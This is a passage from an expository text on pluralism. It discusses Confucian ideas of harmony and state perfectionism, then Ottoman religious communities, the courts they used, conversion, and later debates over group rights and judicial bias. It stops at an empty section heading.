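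According to Li, a ruler and a minister can be in harmony if the minister speaks his mind and the ruler treats him with proper respect, and it is better still if the ruler leaves some decisions to the minister's professional judgment. Li also recognizes a weakness in this arrangement, which is that the best outcome available to Confucius was a kind king who chose not to abuse his power. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that anyone able to interfere arbitrarily in other people's lives dominates them, even if he never interferes. By Pettit's standard, even Yan Ying's ideal court would contain domination. Li concludes that Confucians in a democratic age should look to democratic means. This is a sensible change, but it implies that the classical ideal depended too much on the ruler's character.

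People who cannot work together can still have passive harmony, in which they leave one another alone. Li insists that nobody can impose it from outside. He contrasts it with what the peace researcher Johan Galtung called "negative peace", the absence of violence, which one dominant state could enforce on the whole world. Passive harmony also rules out domination and hostility. Li recommends it when active harmony isn't possible, either as a step towards active harmony or as a pause, but he ranks it lower. A novice and an experienced climber are equally undisturbed in an uncharted wilderness, but only the climber is likely to get home, and people usually learn such skills from one another.

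The brother and sister don't quite fit either kind of harmony, because the parties reconcile their conflict in active harmony and keep apart in passive harmony. A Confucian account of lasting disagreement needs something like Wong's accommodation, in which people stay involved with each other although their conflict remains.

### May a state promote Confucian values?

Political theorists have extended the dispute from families and courts to modern states. Confucians traditionally expected government to improve people's character as well as their material welfare. In today's terms they are perfectionists, who think the state may promote good ways of life and discourage bad ones. But citizens of Seoul or Taipei may be Buddhist, Christian or have no particular religion.

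In *Confucianism and Public Political Discussion*, Mang uses an imaginary case to compare the main positions. A country is considering tax relief for people caring for parents who are over seventy or have a long illness. The reform would be expensive. Many supporters appeal to filial piety (*xiao*), the Confucian virtue of devotion to one's parents. A citizens' assembly must decide whether to adopt the reform and whether the government should promote filial piety. At least a third of its members know little about Confucianism and are not inclined to adopt its values.

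Joseph Chan (*Confucian Perfectionism*, 2014) would let the government promote filial piety, but only piecemeal. Supporters would have to give reasons that someone could accept without accepting all of Confucianism, so they could not argue that filial piety is good because Confucianism is true. Chan worries that a state that adopted a complete moral doctrine would damage civility, the willingness of citizens to look for common ground despite their differences. He calls his position moderate perfectionism.

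Mang accepts moderate perfectionism but denies that it allows what Chan wants. People associate filial piety so closely with Confucianism that a state promoting it would in effect be taking sides. He would not have the state promote it, but would give citizens more freedom in debate. Once they have offered enough independent reasons for the tax relief, they may explain what Confucianism, Christianity or Marxism adds to the case.

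Zhuoyao Li, who wants the state to remain neutral between such doctrines, objects to the additional step. He asks why a speaker should mention Confucianism if the independent reasons are sufficient. Listeners may suspect that the Confucian reasons are the real ones and the neutral ones a disguise. He imagines a Supreme Court judge defending a ruling in this way. Mang answers that he meant his proposal only for ordinary citizens and their representatives, not for judges or heads of state. That answers the example of the judge but leaves some of the suspicion. But listeners who know that a speaker is a Confucian will probably suspect Confucian motives anyway, and if she may not mention them, nobody can question her about them.

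Sungmoon Kim starts from democracy instead. He argues that East Asians should have equal political rights, elected legislatures and independent courts. But he thinks that many of them, whatever their religion, still share habits and moral feelings of Confucian origin. They would discuss rights and laws in terms that make sense in this culture, and Kim calls these terms Confucian public reason. Its content isn't fixed, because citizens keep working out how respect for elders, for example, fits with equality, and they vote while continuing to disagree.

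Zhuoyao Li accuses Kim of inconsistency because Kim defends democracy partly on the grounds that East Asian societies contain many reasonable doctrines, but then gives one of them, Confucianism, a special place. Kim can reply that he makes no claim about the truth of Confucianism and is describing the culture in which these citizens have to make democracy work. But then his case depends on how Confucian that culture is, and Cheang and Ho doubt that anyone can say. They point out that religious people in Japan identify more readily with Shinto and Buddhism than with Confucianism. In China, one-person households rose from 5 per cent in the 1990s to 15 per cent in 2010, and married women have taken on more of the care of their own parents, although tradition put the husband's family first.

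The legislature, courts and rights that Kim proposes would look much the same if a Christian or a Daoist had designed them. If Confucian public reason changes little in practice, giving it priority does little harm but barely advances Confucianism. If it changes a good deal, a citizen who rejects Confucian values has good reason to object. According to Cheang and Ho, Kim accepts that some assimilation of such citizens is unavoidable.

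### Leaving instead of arguing

Cheang and Ho think that Chan, Kim and Zhuoyao Li all expect too much from collective decisions. They want East Asian societies to rely more on exit, which the economist Albert Hirschman contrasted with "voice", trying to change an organisation from within. They propose a form of polycentric governance, in which several centres of decision each have authority over part of the whole. Communities would try out different ways of life under a limited state, and individuals would move to the ones they preferred.

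Cheang and Ho base their argument on the limits of knowledge rather than on a right to autonomy. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no planner can gather all the information a market uses, and they say the same about culture. People interpret the same values differently, social changes interact in ways nobody foresees, and people can't put into words much of what they know about their own customs. A government that promotes "Confucian culture" therefore has to guess what it is. Even the strictest Confucians could benefit from their proposal. A group that could never win a national election might run its own district, as the philosopher Zhang Xianglong has suggested, and show other people what a Confucian life looks like.

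Cheang and Ho reject the need for an overlapping consensus, since groups that govern themselves have less to agree about. Their example is American schools, where federalism eases the conflict over whether to teach evolution or creationism. The example is imperfect because a common rule limits what each state may choose. In 1987 the US Supreme Court struck down a Louisiana law that required schools teaching evolution to teach creationism too. A pupil also cannot move to another state on her own. Cheang and Ho accept that some Confucian communities might be so closed that people born there see no reason to leave, and they are only "cautiously sanguine" about coexistence. An unhappy daughter in Zhang's district could leave only if she had money, somewhere to go and enough education to know that leaving was possible.

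By Li's definitions, the result would be closer to passive than to active harmony. The communities could learn from each other's experiments, but nobody would have to listen to their neighbours or change anything for them. That may be the best available arrangement for groups that can't bear each other's company, but it can't help the brother and sister, because they share a father.

### Harmony and the liberal alternatives

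A modus vivendi requires much less of people than harmony does. The Catholics and Protestants in Rawls's example could keep their truce while each side waited to become strong enough to break it. In Wong's version of harmony, a side that became dominant would still hold back, because it valued its relationship with the other side, and it would be open to finding that the other side had been right about something. This makes harmony more stable where people manage it, but it is also much harder to begin, since enemies can agree to a truce before they have any relationship worth preserving.

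Harmony can begin with vaguer agreement than overlapping consensus, which needs a shared set of political principles, but it then requires more effort. Citizens who honour the constitution for moral reasons have met Rawls's central requirement even if they have no curiosity about their neighbours, whereas Wong wants them to learn why their neighbours live as they do and to adjust to them case by case. He also expects this in families and other relationships that a constitution hardly touches. Li is right that willing participation is part of harmony, so a state could not reasonably enforce it. A diverse society would therefore still need common rules for the people who decline.

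Agonism comes closest to harmony in accepting that conflict will last. Mouffe's adversaries respect each other's right to fight but still try to win. On this view, a party that narrowly passes a law by the agreed procedure owes its opponents only the chance to repeal it. Wong's ideal would also have the party seek a version its opponents could tolerate, even though it has the votes to ignore them. An agonist can answer that appeals to preserve the relationship usually burden the weaker side more. Shun's story supports this, because he was the one who had to be tactful even though his parents hated him. Li's requirement that each party get its due counts against such an arrangement, but Mencius presents Shun as a model son.

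## How did the Ottoman Empire rule through religious communities?

Ottoman rulers required much less of their subjects than Wong's ideal of harmony does. A Christian in seventeenth-century Istanbul had to obey the sultan, pay special taxes and accept that Muslims ranked above her, but she did not have to learn from her Jewish neighbours or adjust to them. In return for her obedience, she could worship as her grandparents had, and a priest could marry her under church law.

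The Ottoman Empire began around 1300 as a small principality in north-western Anatolia and lasted until 1922. Modern writers use the word *millet* for an Ottoman religious community with recognised leaders and authority over some of its own affairs, but an official in 1670 would rarely have used it that way. Instead, he would have known an old legal status for non-Muslims, a procedure for appointing bishops, and a network of Islamic courts that people of any religion could use.

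### Protected subjects

A *dhimmi* was a non-Muslim subject protected under Islamic law in return for loyalty, a special tax (the jizya) and lower legal standing. The Ottomans inherited this status from earlier Muslim states. Braude (2014), in *Christians and Jews in the Ottoman Empire*, gives three reasons why it arose. Muslims believed that Jews and Christians had received the same revelation as Muhammad, though in a corrupted form. The first Muslim armies also conquered too many people too quickly to convert them. And the Persian empire, whose administrative methods the conquerors adopted, had already allowed Jews and dissident Christians to run their own communities. Braude thinks this last reason may have mattered most, so much of what was later regarded as Islamic policy predated Islam.

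The jizya was a poll tax on adult non-Muslim men. Until the late seventeenth century officials usually assessed it by household, but in 1691 the government began to charge each man at one of three rates according to his wealth. Non-Muslims also paid higher customs duties, though most did not have to serve in the army. Braude says the terms varied too much to say which group carried the heavier burden overall, but that the money clearly benefited Muslims more. The rules on worship also marked non-Muslims' lower rank. In principle, a congregation could repair an old church or synagogue but could not build a new one, and the building had to be lower than the mosques. Churches could not ring bells.

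### The sultan's letter

The patriarch of Constantinople headed most of the empire's Orthodox Christians. In *The Ecumenical Patriarchate of Constantinople*, Sfondiles (2019) reconstructs how patriarchs were appointed in the seventeenth century. A synod of metropolitans, the senior bishops, elected a candidate and submitted his name to the government, which could refuse him, as it did Neofytos V in 1707. If the government agreed, the candidate paid an accession fee and received a *berat*, the letter of appointment that the sultan gave to all his officials. The grand vizier also gave him a robe of honour.

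Dionysios III, who became patriarch in 1662, owed an accession fee of 930,000 akçe, the small silver coin the treasury used for its accounts. He then had to pay about 290,000 akçe a year to supply the palace's Gardeners' Regiment with meat.

The appointment was a personal grant from the sultan, so the berat lapsed when he died or lost his throne, and its holder had to obtain a new one. In 1695 the patriarch of Peć, who headed the Serbian church, complained that he could not collect alms because the new sultan had not yet renewed his berat. The historian Halil Inalcik compared a patriarch's legal position to that of a guild warden, whom the members of a craft elected and the sultan confirmed.

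The patriarch's job was also insecure. Sfondiles lists 42 patriarchal terms between 1646 and 1714, many of them served by the same few men, and the government hanged two reigning patriarchs for treason in the 1650s. Each change brought the treasury another fee, and factions of bishops and rich laymen often wanted a change for their own reasons.

Jews had no comparable leader for most of Ottoman history, and their congregations chose their own rabbis. Istanbul had a chief rabbi in the decades after the conquest, but the office lapsed in the 1520s. Sultan Mahmud II did not appoint a chief rabbi with a berat like a patriarch's until 1835.

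### What the leaders controlled

Dionysios's letter is the best short guide to a patriarch's powers, although it survives only in Greek and historians disagree about whether it is genuine. Elif Bayraktar Tellan thinks four of its articles come from later letters, while Paraskevas Konortas accepts the date of 1662. The article on marriage, which is not one of the four, forbids anyone to come between the patriarch and Christians who want to marry or divorce, unless the sultan orders it. Other articles let the patriarch discipline the clergy under church law, take over their property, and collect dues from parishes, weddings, fairs and monasteries. The letter also forbids forcing Christians to convert to Islam.

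Community leaders also ran schools and charities, often with money from merchants and guilds. One of the patriarch's officials had the job of looking after refugees and the poor and suing people who oppressed them.

Church courts could fine people, excommunicate them or hand them over to Ottoman officials. The gravest penalty was *aphorismos*, which cut a person off from the community, denied him burial and condemned him in the afterlife. Muslim officials respected this penalty enough to ask for it. In 1784 a tax collector on the island of Andros wanted a new valuation of property and asked the bishop to pronounce an aphorismos in case the Christian assessors were dishonest.

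The governor's officers and the kadı, the judge of the Islamic court, handled serious crime and public order. The kadı also heard any dispute involving a Muslim. According to Islamic Law Blog's *Country Profile* (2015), the sultan and his council appointed most local judges and sent them to the districts. Bishops had no general power to tax. They collected church dues, but kadıs or other officials collected the jizya, and leading laymen in the towns often assessed and collected their Christian neighbours' other taxes.

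In many places these laymen affected daily life more than the patriarch did. The English traveller George Wheler, who visited Athens in 1675, found that each of its eight quarters chose a respected elder and that the eight settled disputes among Christians. They did so partly to keep their neighbours out of the Ottoman court. Elsewhere, village elders judged cases of insult, petty theft and trespass by local custom, though they had no official authority.

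### One estate, two courts

Suppose an Orthodox furrier in Sofia dies without a will in 1670. He was a widower with two children, Elena and Manol, and he leaves a house and a shop worth 90,000 akçe in total. Elena and her husband Petar want half of the estate, but Manol wants more than half for himself.

Church law, which came from Byzantium, gives a daughter the same share as a son, so Elena would receive 45,000 akçe. Islamic law gives a son twice a daughter's share, so she would receive 30,000 and Manol 60,000. The choice of court is worth 15,000 akçe to each of them. Orthodox people in Sofia could take a dispute to the bishop, the elders of their community or the Ottoman court, as *Kadi Courts in the Ottoman Balkans and Christians in 18th Century* explains.

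Elena and Petar go to the metropolitan of Sofia. He hears them with a few clergymen and laymen beside him and awards Elena half. But he has less authority over an inheritance than he would over her marriage. Sfondiles says the 1662 letter gave the patriarch power over inheritance, yet the articles he translates concern the property of the clergy, and none mentions a layman's estate. The government regards the metropolitan as an arbitrator whom two Christians have chosen to consult. If Manol accepts the award, no Ottoman official needs to know about it.

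If Manol does not accept the metropolitan's award, he can go to the kadı without anybody's permission. The Ottomans followed the legal school of Abu Hanifa, an eighth-century jurist who held that Muslim judges could decide all disputes among non-Muslims except those about marriage and divorce (Kenanoglu 2011, *Is Millet System a Reality or a Myth?*). The kadı does not have to defer to the award. He applies the Islamic shares, and Manol gets his 60,000. The metropolitan can still threaten Manol with excommunication, so Manol has to decide whether the extra money is worth a quarrel with his church and most of his neighbours.

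In practice the family would have good reasons to compromise, and Elena might accept 38,000. Both sides might still pay the kadı to register the agreement, because his certificate would protect them if one side changed its mind or a tax official questioned Elena's title.

If Manol had become a Muslim, only the kadı could have heard the case. If he had converted before his father's death, he would have received nothing, because Islamic law does not let a Muslim inherit from a Christian.

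The kadı also had to hear cases in which the state was a party. In Sofia in 1619, an official claimed the house of a dead goldsmith named Mancho for the treasury, saying he had left no other heirs. His widow, Milka, replied that it had never been his, because she had inherited it from her father. Two Muslims testified for her, and the court advised the official to drop his claim.

The table gives the usual division of work in the seventeenth century. It leaves out the elders and a good deal of local variation.

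| Matter | Church court | Kadı's court | Could the parties choose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discipline of a priest | Yes | Not normally | No |
| Marriage or divorce of two Christians | Yes, under the sultan's letter | Yes, in practice | Yes, against the church's wishes |
| A layman's estate, with Christian heirs | As arbitrator | Yes | Yes, but any heir could go to the kadı |
| Debt or contract between Christians | As arbitrator | Yes | Yes, on the same terms |
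| Murder, robbery, public disorder | No | Yes, with the governor's officers | No |
| Any dispute with a Muslim or the treasury | No | Yes | No |

The row on marriage shows how far practice could differ from the sultan's letters. The church was reluctant to grant divorces, allowed nobody more than three marriages and forbade marriage between fairly distant relatives. Its fees were also higher. A kadı charged 25 akçe to register a first marriage in 1609, while a bishop charged 80 in 1633. Enough Christians therefore married and divorced before the kadı to worry the patriarchs, who repeatedly obtained orders against the practice. In a register of 100 marriage cases from 1662 to 1685, kept by the church court of Galata, a district of Istanbul, 27 of the divorces had first gone through a kadı's court. The register includes only people who later came back to the church, so the full number may have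 been much higher.

Gradeva (1997), in *Orthodox Christians in the Kadı Courts*, likewise found from the records of Sofia and other Balkan cities that Christians often preferred the kadı to the church. *Legal Plurality in Family Law* (2022) describes Christians in Istanbul making the same choice. The patriarchs eventually made some concessions. They issued letters that let people remarry in church after a kadı's divorce, and in 1717 Jeremiah III accepted divorce by mutual consent, which Byzantine law had forbidden.

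### Was there a millet system?

In the much tidier textbook account, Mehmed II organised his non-Muslim subjects into three self-governing nations after he conquered Constantinople in 1453. He gave the Greeks to the patriarch Gennadios, the Armenians to a bishop brought from Bursa, and the Jews to the rabbi Moses Capsali. Each leader received a charter and ruled his people throughout the empire, and the arrangement lasted four centuries. Versions of this account still circulate. Hartford International's *Case Studies in Coexistence, Part 3*, published in 2026, presents the millet system as an elaborate framework with legally recognised communal bodies, though it stresses that the order was unequal.

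In 1982 Braude concluded that the founding stories were later inventions. Orthodox History's *The Donation of Mehmet* retells his argument for Orthodox readers. Mehmed did appoint Gennadios, on 6 January 1454 according to Philippides, but nobody has produced the charter, and the oldest surviving letter for a patriarch dates from 1483.

Patriarchs had a motive to claim that a sultan had once given them a charter, because it could help protect their churches. In one Greek tradition, Sultan Selim I threatened to seize the churches of Istanbul around 1520. The patriarch answered that Mehmed had guaranteed the churches in writing but that the document had burned, and he brought in very old janissaries (the sultan's standing infantry) to swear that they remembered the promise. Philippides suggests that patriarchs who needed such documents may simply have claimed that they had once existed.

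The patriarchs of Antioch, Jerusalem and Alexandria kept their own jurisdictions, as did the churches of Cyprus, Ohrid and Peć. Kenanoglu notes that a single Orthodox nation should have had a single head. Before the nineteenth century, officials usually called the Orthodox a *taife* (group) or unbelievers. Braude concluded that there had been only "a set of arrangements, largely local, with considerable variation over time and place".

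Most historians now accept this for the early centuries, though some think he went too far. Michael Ursinus found earlier uses of *millet* for non-Muslims, and Daniel Goffman would keep the word as long as historians say which place and period they mean. The encyclopedia article *Millet System* keeps the term "for want of a better one". *Burying the Millet System* (Ueno 2025) introduces a new book on how the arrangements between the state and the religious authorities developed.

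Kenanoglu goes further than Braude and denies that non-Muslims had any legal autonomy. In his view, patriarchs and chief rabbis were tax farmers, people who paid the state for the right to collect certain revenues. He points to official documents, which describe a kadı's district as under his jurisdiction but a patriarch's as under his tax farm. He also thinks religious leaders' rulings had little effect because nobody had to obey them.

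He is right that all of this authority came from the sultan, who could take it back. His evidence on wording is less decisive for earlier centuries, because the dated documents he lists begin in 1714, the year in which, according to Konortas, the patriarch became a tax farmer for life. Sfondiles adds that historians may overrate the patriarch's role as a tax farmer because so many of the surviving records are about money. The patriarchs also had a good deal of power in practice, though the law protected very little of it from the sultan. People often obeyed the church courts. A man who feared for his burial had a reason to comply whether or not the sultan's law required it, and the tax collector on Andros evidently expected the bishop's curse to work.

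In *The Ottoman Millet System*, Barkey and Gavrilis (2016) use the term "millet system", which Braude distrusts, and treat the arrangement as a successful case of non-territorial autonomy. Under this kind of self-rule, rights belong to a community's members wherever they live, whereas a federal state gives self-rule to a region. It suited the empire because Greeks, Armenians and Jews lived on neighbouring streets and no boundary could have separated them. For example, a bishop could marry Orthodox couples in a mixed town without governing the town.

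The two views have much in common. Braude asks how old and how uniform the arrangements were, while Barkey and Gavrilis focus more on what they achieved. Barkey and Gavrilis also say that rulers built the arrangements up through improvised negotiations with religious leaders, which agrees with Braude and rules out a founding charter. Both accounts describe bargains that varied with circumstances, and Barkey and Gavrilis add that autonomy kept minorities under state control and that later admirers idealised it. It remains disputed whether these bargains, taken as a whole, were a success. Elena's position depended on her metropolitan, her kadı and her brother, while a Jew in Salonica or a fisherman on Naxos dealt with different institutions. Barkey and Gavrilis's verdict is most convincing as a claim about survival, because these communities kept their religions and institutions for centuries.

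The empire's religious communities mostly left one another alone, but Muslims dominated the rest, so the Ottoman order fell short even of what Chenyang Li calls passive harmony. It was closer to a modus vivendi, though the parties that made it were far from equal in strength.

### Equality and written constitutions

A system in the strict sense appeared only in the nineteenth century, during the Tanzimat ("reorganisation") reforms. In the Edict of Gülhane of 1839, the sultan promised security of life, honour and property to all his subjects, whatever their religion. The Reform Edict of 1856 promised them equal access to public office and state schools, and mixed courts for disputes between Muslims and others. The government also abolished the jizya but replaced it with a tax on men who did not serve in the army, and in practice most non-Muslims went on paying.

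The government formalised the communities even as it promised their members equality. In the 1856 edict, the sultan told each community to review its privileges and propose reforms. He wanted fixed incomes for the higher clergy in place of irregular dues, and elected bodies of clergy and laymen to manage secular business. The Orthodox produced their regulations between 1860 and 1862, the Armenians obtained a constitution in 1863, and the Jews followed in 1865.

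These documents moved power from clergymen to laymen. The Orthodox regulations created a permanent council of four metropolitans and eight laymen to supervise schools, hospitals and finances. The Armenian constitution set up an assembly of 140 members and reserved only 20 seats for the clergy of Istanbul. Among the Jews, 60 elected laymen chose 20 rabbis to sit with them.

Laymen had influence in the church long before the constitutions. By the seventeenth century, they held six of the nine highest posts around the patriarch, and rich merchants lent the church money and expected favours in return. The constitutions gave such people a formal role, made them answerable to voters of a sort, and let a wider circle of merchants and professionals compete with them.

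The number of recognised communities also grew. Protestants received a charter in 1850, and in 1870 the sultan approved a separate Bulgarian church. By then a group that wanted schools, courts or a voice in government had good reason to claim to be a millet. The constitution of 1876 called every subject an Ottoman and declared all Ottomans equal before the law, but it also preserved the privileges of the religious communities. The state therefore treated a Christian as an equal citizen in some matters and as a member of a millet in others.

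Elena's dispute would have gone somewhat differently by this time. The Reform Edict allowed heirs of the same non-Muslim religion to have an inheritance case sent to their community's council, but only if they asked. This made the old custom of consulting the metropolitan a legal option. Community courts gained written rules just as they were losing much of their other work to new state courts, which were taking over criminal and commercial cases. Officials often presented the new rules as ancient privileges, which helps explain why textbooks came to credit a nineteenth-century system to Mehmed II.

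### Rules, units, exit and judges

The sultan set the common rules. He worked within Islamic law, which he could not openly reject, and added his own regulations on land, taxes and crime. Patriarchs and village elders could petition him, often successfully, but they had no vote on the rules until a short-lived parliament met in 1877.

The self-governing unit was officially the religious community, but it was often smaller, such as a diocese, a Jewish congregation, a town quarter or an island. Everyone had to belong to a community, and authority depended more on membership than on territory, so neighbours could live under different marriage laws.

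Christians could take a single case out of the church's jurisdiction by paying the kadı's fee, and many did. Leaving the community for good was harder, because it usually meant becoming a Muslim. Converts lost their inheritance from Christian parents and could not safely convert back.

Disputes between communities went to judges who belonged to the ruling religion. In 1699 some Jews of Istanbul complained that when the sultan returned from Edirne, the patriarch now greeted him before they did, although they had gone first in earlier years. The sultan referred the question to the kadı of Istanbul, who decided for the patriarch. The Jews then obtained a certificate in their favour from the master of protocol, and the sultan issued a second order telling the Jews to stop causing trouble.

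## What did communal self-rule cost individuals, and why did it end?

The Jews and the patriarch who quarrelled over who should greet the sultan first were each defending their community's rank. Neither had reason to speak for a Jew who no longer believed, or for a Christian who thought the patriarch was wrong about God. The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka thinks such people suffered under the Ottoman peace. In "Two Models of Pluralism and Tolerance", published in the collection *Toleration* (Heyd 1996), he argues that the empire was "a federation of theocracies" that tolerated religious groups without giving their members freedom to dissent.

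### Peace between groups, freedom within them

Rawls treated individual freedom of conscience as the lesson of Europe's Wars of Religion. Kymlicka draws a narrower lesson, that religions have to tolerate one another. A state can arrange this by letting each person choose, change or abandon a religion, or by letting each religion govern its own followers. Under the second arrangement, religious leaders may punish heretics in their own community while living at peace with other religions. France had something close to the Ottoman arrangement under the Edict of Nantes of 1598, which let Protestants build churches only in certain places and with a licence.

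This is a problem for one of Rawls's main arguments. Rawls imagined people choosing principles of justice without knowing who they would be. Any of them might belong to a minority, so he thought they would insist on equal liberties for individuals. But someone who fears only persecution by other groups could just as well ask for self-government for her own group. She needs individual liberty if she might come to disagree with her own group, and that possibility matters only if people have an interest in being able to question and change their beliefs. Kymlicka calls this interest autonomy, finds it in John Stuart Mill, and says liberals should defend it openly.

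Rawls had come to doubt that they could, since many citizens reject Mill's ideal as a guide to life. He proposed that citizens accept it only for political purposes, whatever they believe about themselves in private. Kymlicka responds with a Canadian case, *Hofer v. Hofer*. A colony of Hutterites, a Christian sect that holds property in common, expelled two lifelong members for apostasy. They sued for a share of what they had helped to build, complaining that nobody could leave "without abandoning everything, even the clothes on their backs". The Supreme Court sided with the colony. Justice Pigeon dissented because he thought freedom of religion had to include a practical freedom to leave a religion. Kymlicka argues that anyone who accepts autonomy in politics must agree with Pigeon, and that the colony would then also lose power over its members' private lives.

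The philosopher Moshe Halbertal, replying in the same volume, denies that freedom requires this kind of autonomy. He sees nothing intolerant in how Orthodox Jewish schools and kibbutzim bring children up in particular values without training them to choose among ways of life. He may well be right about schools, but a man who has already lost his faith doesn't need a theory of autonomy to object when his community punishes him for it.

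Kymlicka's philosophy is stronger than his history, which repeats the textbook story of three self-governing communities and so overstates the bishops' power. Christians could take a marriage to the kadı, but they still had to belong to some religion. The political theorist Michael Walzer says that "everyone had to be a member somewhere" and that members had no rights of conscience against their own community. He does find some limited toleration. The Karaites, Jews who reject the authority of the Talmud, obtained separate tax arrangements in the sixteenth century, though not full recognition.

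Muslim dissenters had less freedom. The sixteenth-century Ottoman sultans regarded the Kızılbaş, Anatolian followers of the Safavid shahs of Iran, as heretics and rebels, and Ottoman armies killed many of them. Because the Kızılbaş counted as Muslims, they had no patriarch to negotiate for them.

### Two defences

Chandran Kukathas thinks a society can be free even if many of the groups in it are not. Kukathas (2003), in *The liberal archipelago*, makes freedom of association the fundamental principle of a free society. Norton (2021), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, sums up what follows in practice: minorities get no special rights, but they may run themselves illiberally, and members who object can leave. (Kymlicka lists Kukathas among the defenders of group rights, which is a little misleading, because Kukathas rests the group's authority on its members' freedom to associate.)

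One worry is that a self-governing religious group may keep women at home. According to the Mises Institute's *The Inviolable Conscience*, Kukathas replies that nobody is forcing these women to act against their consciences so long as they are free to leave. On this view, a state that made the group change would be coercing everyone who wanted to carry on as before.

Much depends on what "freely" means. Kukathas holds that people can be free to leave even if they lose a great deal by leaving, which implies that the two former Hutterites were free. He also wrote in 1992 that freedom to leave has substance only if a wider society will take people in. Baccarini and Perhat (2021), in *Living According to Conscience*, share his aim of protecting conscience but argue that relying on exit does not adequately protect it.

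*Tolerance, Minorities, and Ideological Perspectives* (Alkiek, 2018), published by the Yaqeen Institute, a Muslim research organisation in the United States, defends the Ottoman arrangement. It opens with Spain's expulsion of the Moriscos, the descendants of Muslims whom Spain had forced to become Christians. In 1609 the king gave them three days to leave, and some 300,000 went. Alkiek argues that the Ottomans did well by comparison, and that critics who call them intolerant are applying a liberal standard with its own cultural origins. She also explains that a community might forbid apostasy because, if religion is people's most important identity and holds their society together, a member who leaves harms everybody else.

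The comparison with Spain is fair. Alkiek's description of the patriarchs is less reliable. She says that only their own communities could replace them, but the government hanged two in the 1650s. Her case against apostasy also assumes that religion is a person's most important identity, which someone who has stopped believing may no longer accept. The argument therefore explains why his neighbours want to punish him but gives him no reason to accept the punishment.

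### What leaving involved

Suppose Elena, the furrier's daughter from Sofia, wants to leave her husband Petar in 1675. If the metropolitan refuses her a divorce, she can ask the kadı for a *hul* divorce, but Petar has to agree to it. In a *hul* divorce, the wife usually gives up money her husband owes her under the marriage contract.

*Legal Plurality in Family Law* examines the registers of the Islamic courts and the patriarch's court in late seventeenth-century Istanbul and concludes that mostly Orthodox men took advantage of the choice between them. Women mainly used the patriarch's court, which treated them better in some kinds of divorce. Some historians have thought instead that *hul* drew Christian women to the Islamic courts. Islamic law also let a husband repudiate his wife without her consent, so a man who used it to escape the church's rules could deprive his wife of the church's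 protection.

If Petar won't agree, Elena can declare herself a Muslim before the kadı. A Muslim woman may not be married to a Christian, so the judge invites Petar to convert too, and dissolves the marriage if he declines. Elena's young children become Muslims with her. She loses any inheritance from her Christian relatives, but she can marry again. Erdelyi (2015) mentions historians' accounts of Venetian women in Istanbul who used conversion to get rid of unpleasant husbands.

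Conversion could also trap a woman who had not chosen it. In *Armenian women, legal bargaining, and gendered politics of conversion*, Semerdjian examined 22 Armenian conversions in seventeenth- and eighteenth-century Aleppo. Some women converted to escape an unwanted marriage. Others suddenly found themselves married to Muslims and mothers of Muslim children, and went to court to keep their ties to their church. Some asked for a Christian burial. Semerdjian considers conversion rare in this community, and 22 cases cannot show which of these experiences was more common.

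Once Elena had converted to Islam, she could not legally leave it. Under the law that the kadıs applied, a man who left faced death unless he repented, and a woman faced prison until she did. As late as 1843, the government executed a young Armenian in Istanbul who had become a Muslim and then returned to his church. After protests from the British ambassador, the sultan promised in 1844 to prevent such executions, though people who left Islam still ran serious risks from officials and neighbours.

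Moving from one church to another was usually safer, but it could still ruin a person. In 1846 the Armenian patriarch excommunicated the followers of American Protestant missionaries. Landlords evicted them, guilds shut them out of their trades and bakers refused to sell them bread. Their troubles eased only when the government recognised them as a separate community.

The Ottoman order therefore fails Kukathas's own test. A Christian could leave her community at great personal loss, but the society outside it consisted of other religious communities. If she joined the largest, the Muslim community, she could not lawfully leave it.

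### What the court registers show

Historians have disagreed about how fairly the kadı treated Christians in disputes with Muslims. In *Judicial Biases in Ottoman Istanbul*, Kuran and Lustig (2012) tried to measure this using 15 court registers from central Istanbul and the port district of Galata, from between 1602 and 1697. The registers contain 10,080 entries, 2,282 of them commercial trials. The scribes noted each litigant's religion, the evidence and the verdict, so Kuran and Lustig could compare how often plaintiffs won.

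| Plaintiff | Defendant | Trials | Plaintiff won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muslim | Muslim | 1,413 | 59.0% |
| Christian | Christian | 377 | 59.4% |
| Muslim | Christian | 224 | 57.6% |
| Christian | Muslim | 96 | 71.9% |

Kuran and Lustig conclude that the judges favoured Muslims, even though Christians who sued Muslims won more often than Muslims who sued Christians. Christians also sued Muslims less than half as often as Muslims sued them. One would expect both results if Christians feared an unfair hearing and went to court only when their case was very strong. Foreign companies that sue American ones in American courts show a similar pattern.

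Christians had good reason to be afraid, because all the judges were Muslims and a non-Muslim could not testify against a Muslim. A Christian who sold cloth to a Muslim on credit therefore needed Muslim witnesses to the sale. He could register the contract for one to three days' wages of a skilled worker, but in law a document counted for little unless its witnesses appeared to confirm it. Registration was still worthwhile, since plaintiffs won 83.9 per cent of cases when only they produced a document and 7.2 per cent when only the defendant did.

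Kuran and Lustig also ran a regression that held constant the subject of the dispute and the presence of state officials. A non-Muslim plaintiff's odds of winning were still about 1.7 times as high against a Muslim as against another non-Muslim. When they also accounted for documents, the difference was no longer statistically significant. They infer that Christians with written evidence worried less about the judge.

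The rule about witnesses was openly discriminatory, so that bias can be established without statistics. Kuran and Lustig say that judges obeyed the rule strictly and that no Christian or Jew testified in any suit between two Muslims. Sixteen Christian witnesses do appear in suits that Christians brought against Muslims, but the count does not show which side called them. Win rates are weaker evidence of bias because the registers record only trials, and most disputes never reached one. Nobody knows how many Christians settled for less than they were owed, or let a debt go.

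Christians may also have sued less for reasons other than fear. About two-thirds of the trials between Muslims and Christians concerned debt, and the Muslim was usually the lender, so Muslims had more occasion to sue. By Kuran and Lustig's percentages, about 158 of the 224 suits that Muslims brought and about 51 of the 96 that Christians brought were over debt. Without these cases, Muslims brought about 66 suits and Christians about 45. Kuran and Lustig accept that the imbalance in debt cases need not indicate bias, because the two groups won such cases at statistically similar rates.

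Their argument about state officials has a similar weakness. Subjects who sued an official won 86.3 per cent of the time, while officials who sued a subject won only 30.9 per cent. Kuran and Lustig again conclude that people challenged officials only when they were almost certain to win. But subjects sued officials 80 times and officials sued subjects 68 times, so the counts don't suggest that subjects were avoiding court. The result could also mean that judges were willing to rule against officials.

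The study covers commerce in the capital, where the sultan could watch his judges most closely. It can't show how a village kadı treated Christians, or what happened to women like Elena. The Economic History Society's *The financial power of the powerless* describes a later study, which found that the courts' partiality also hurt the people it favoured. Lenders charged Muslims, men and people with connections to the sultan more, because loans to them were harder to enforce.

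### Why the order broke down

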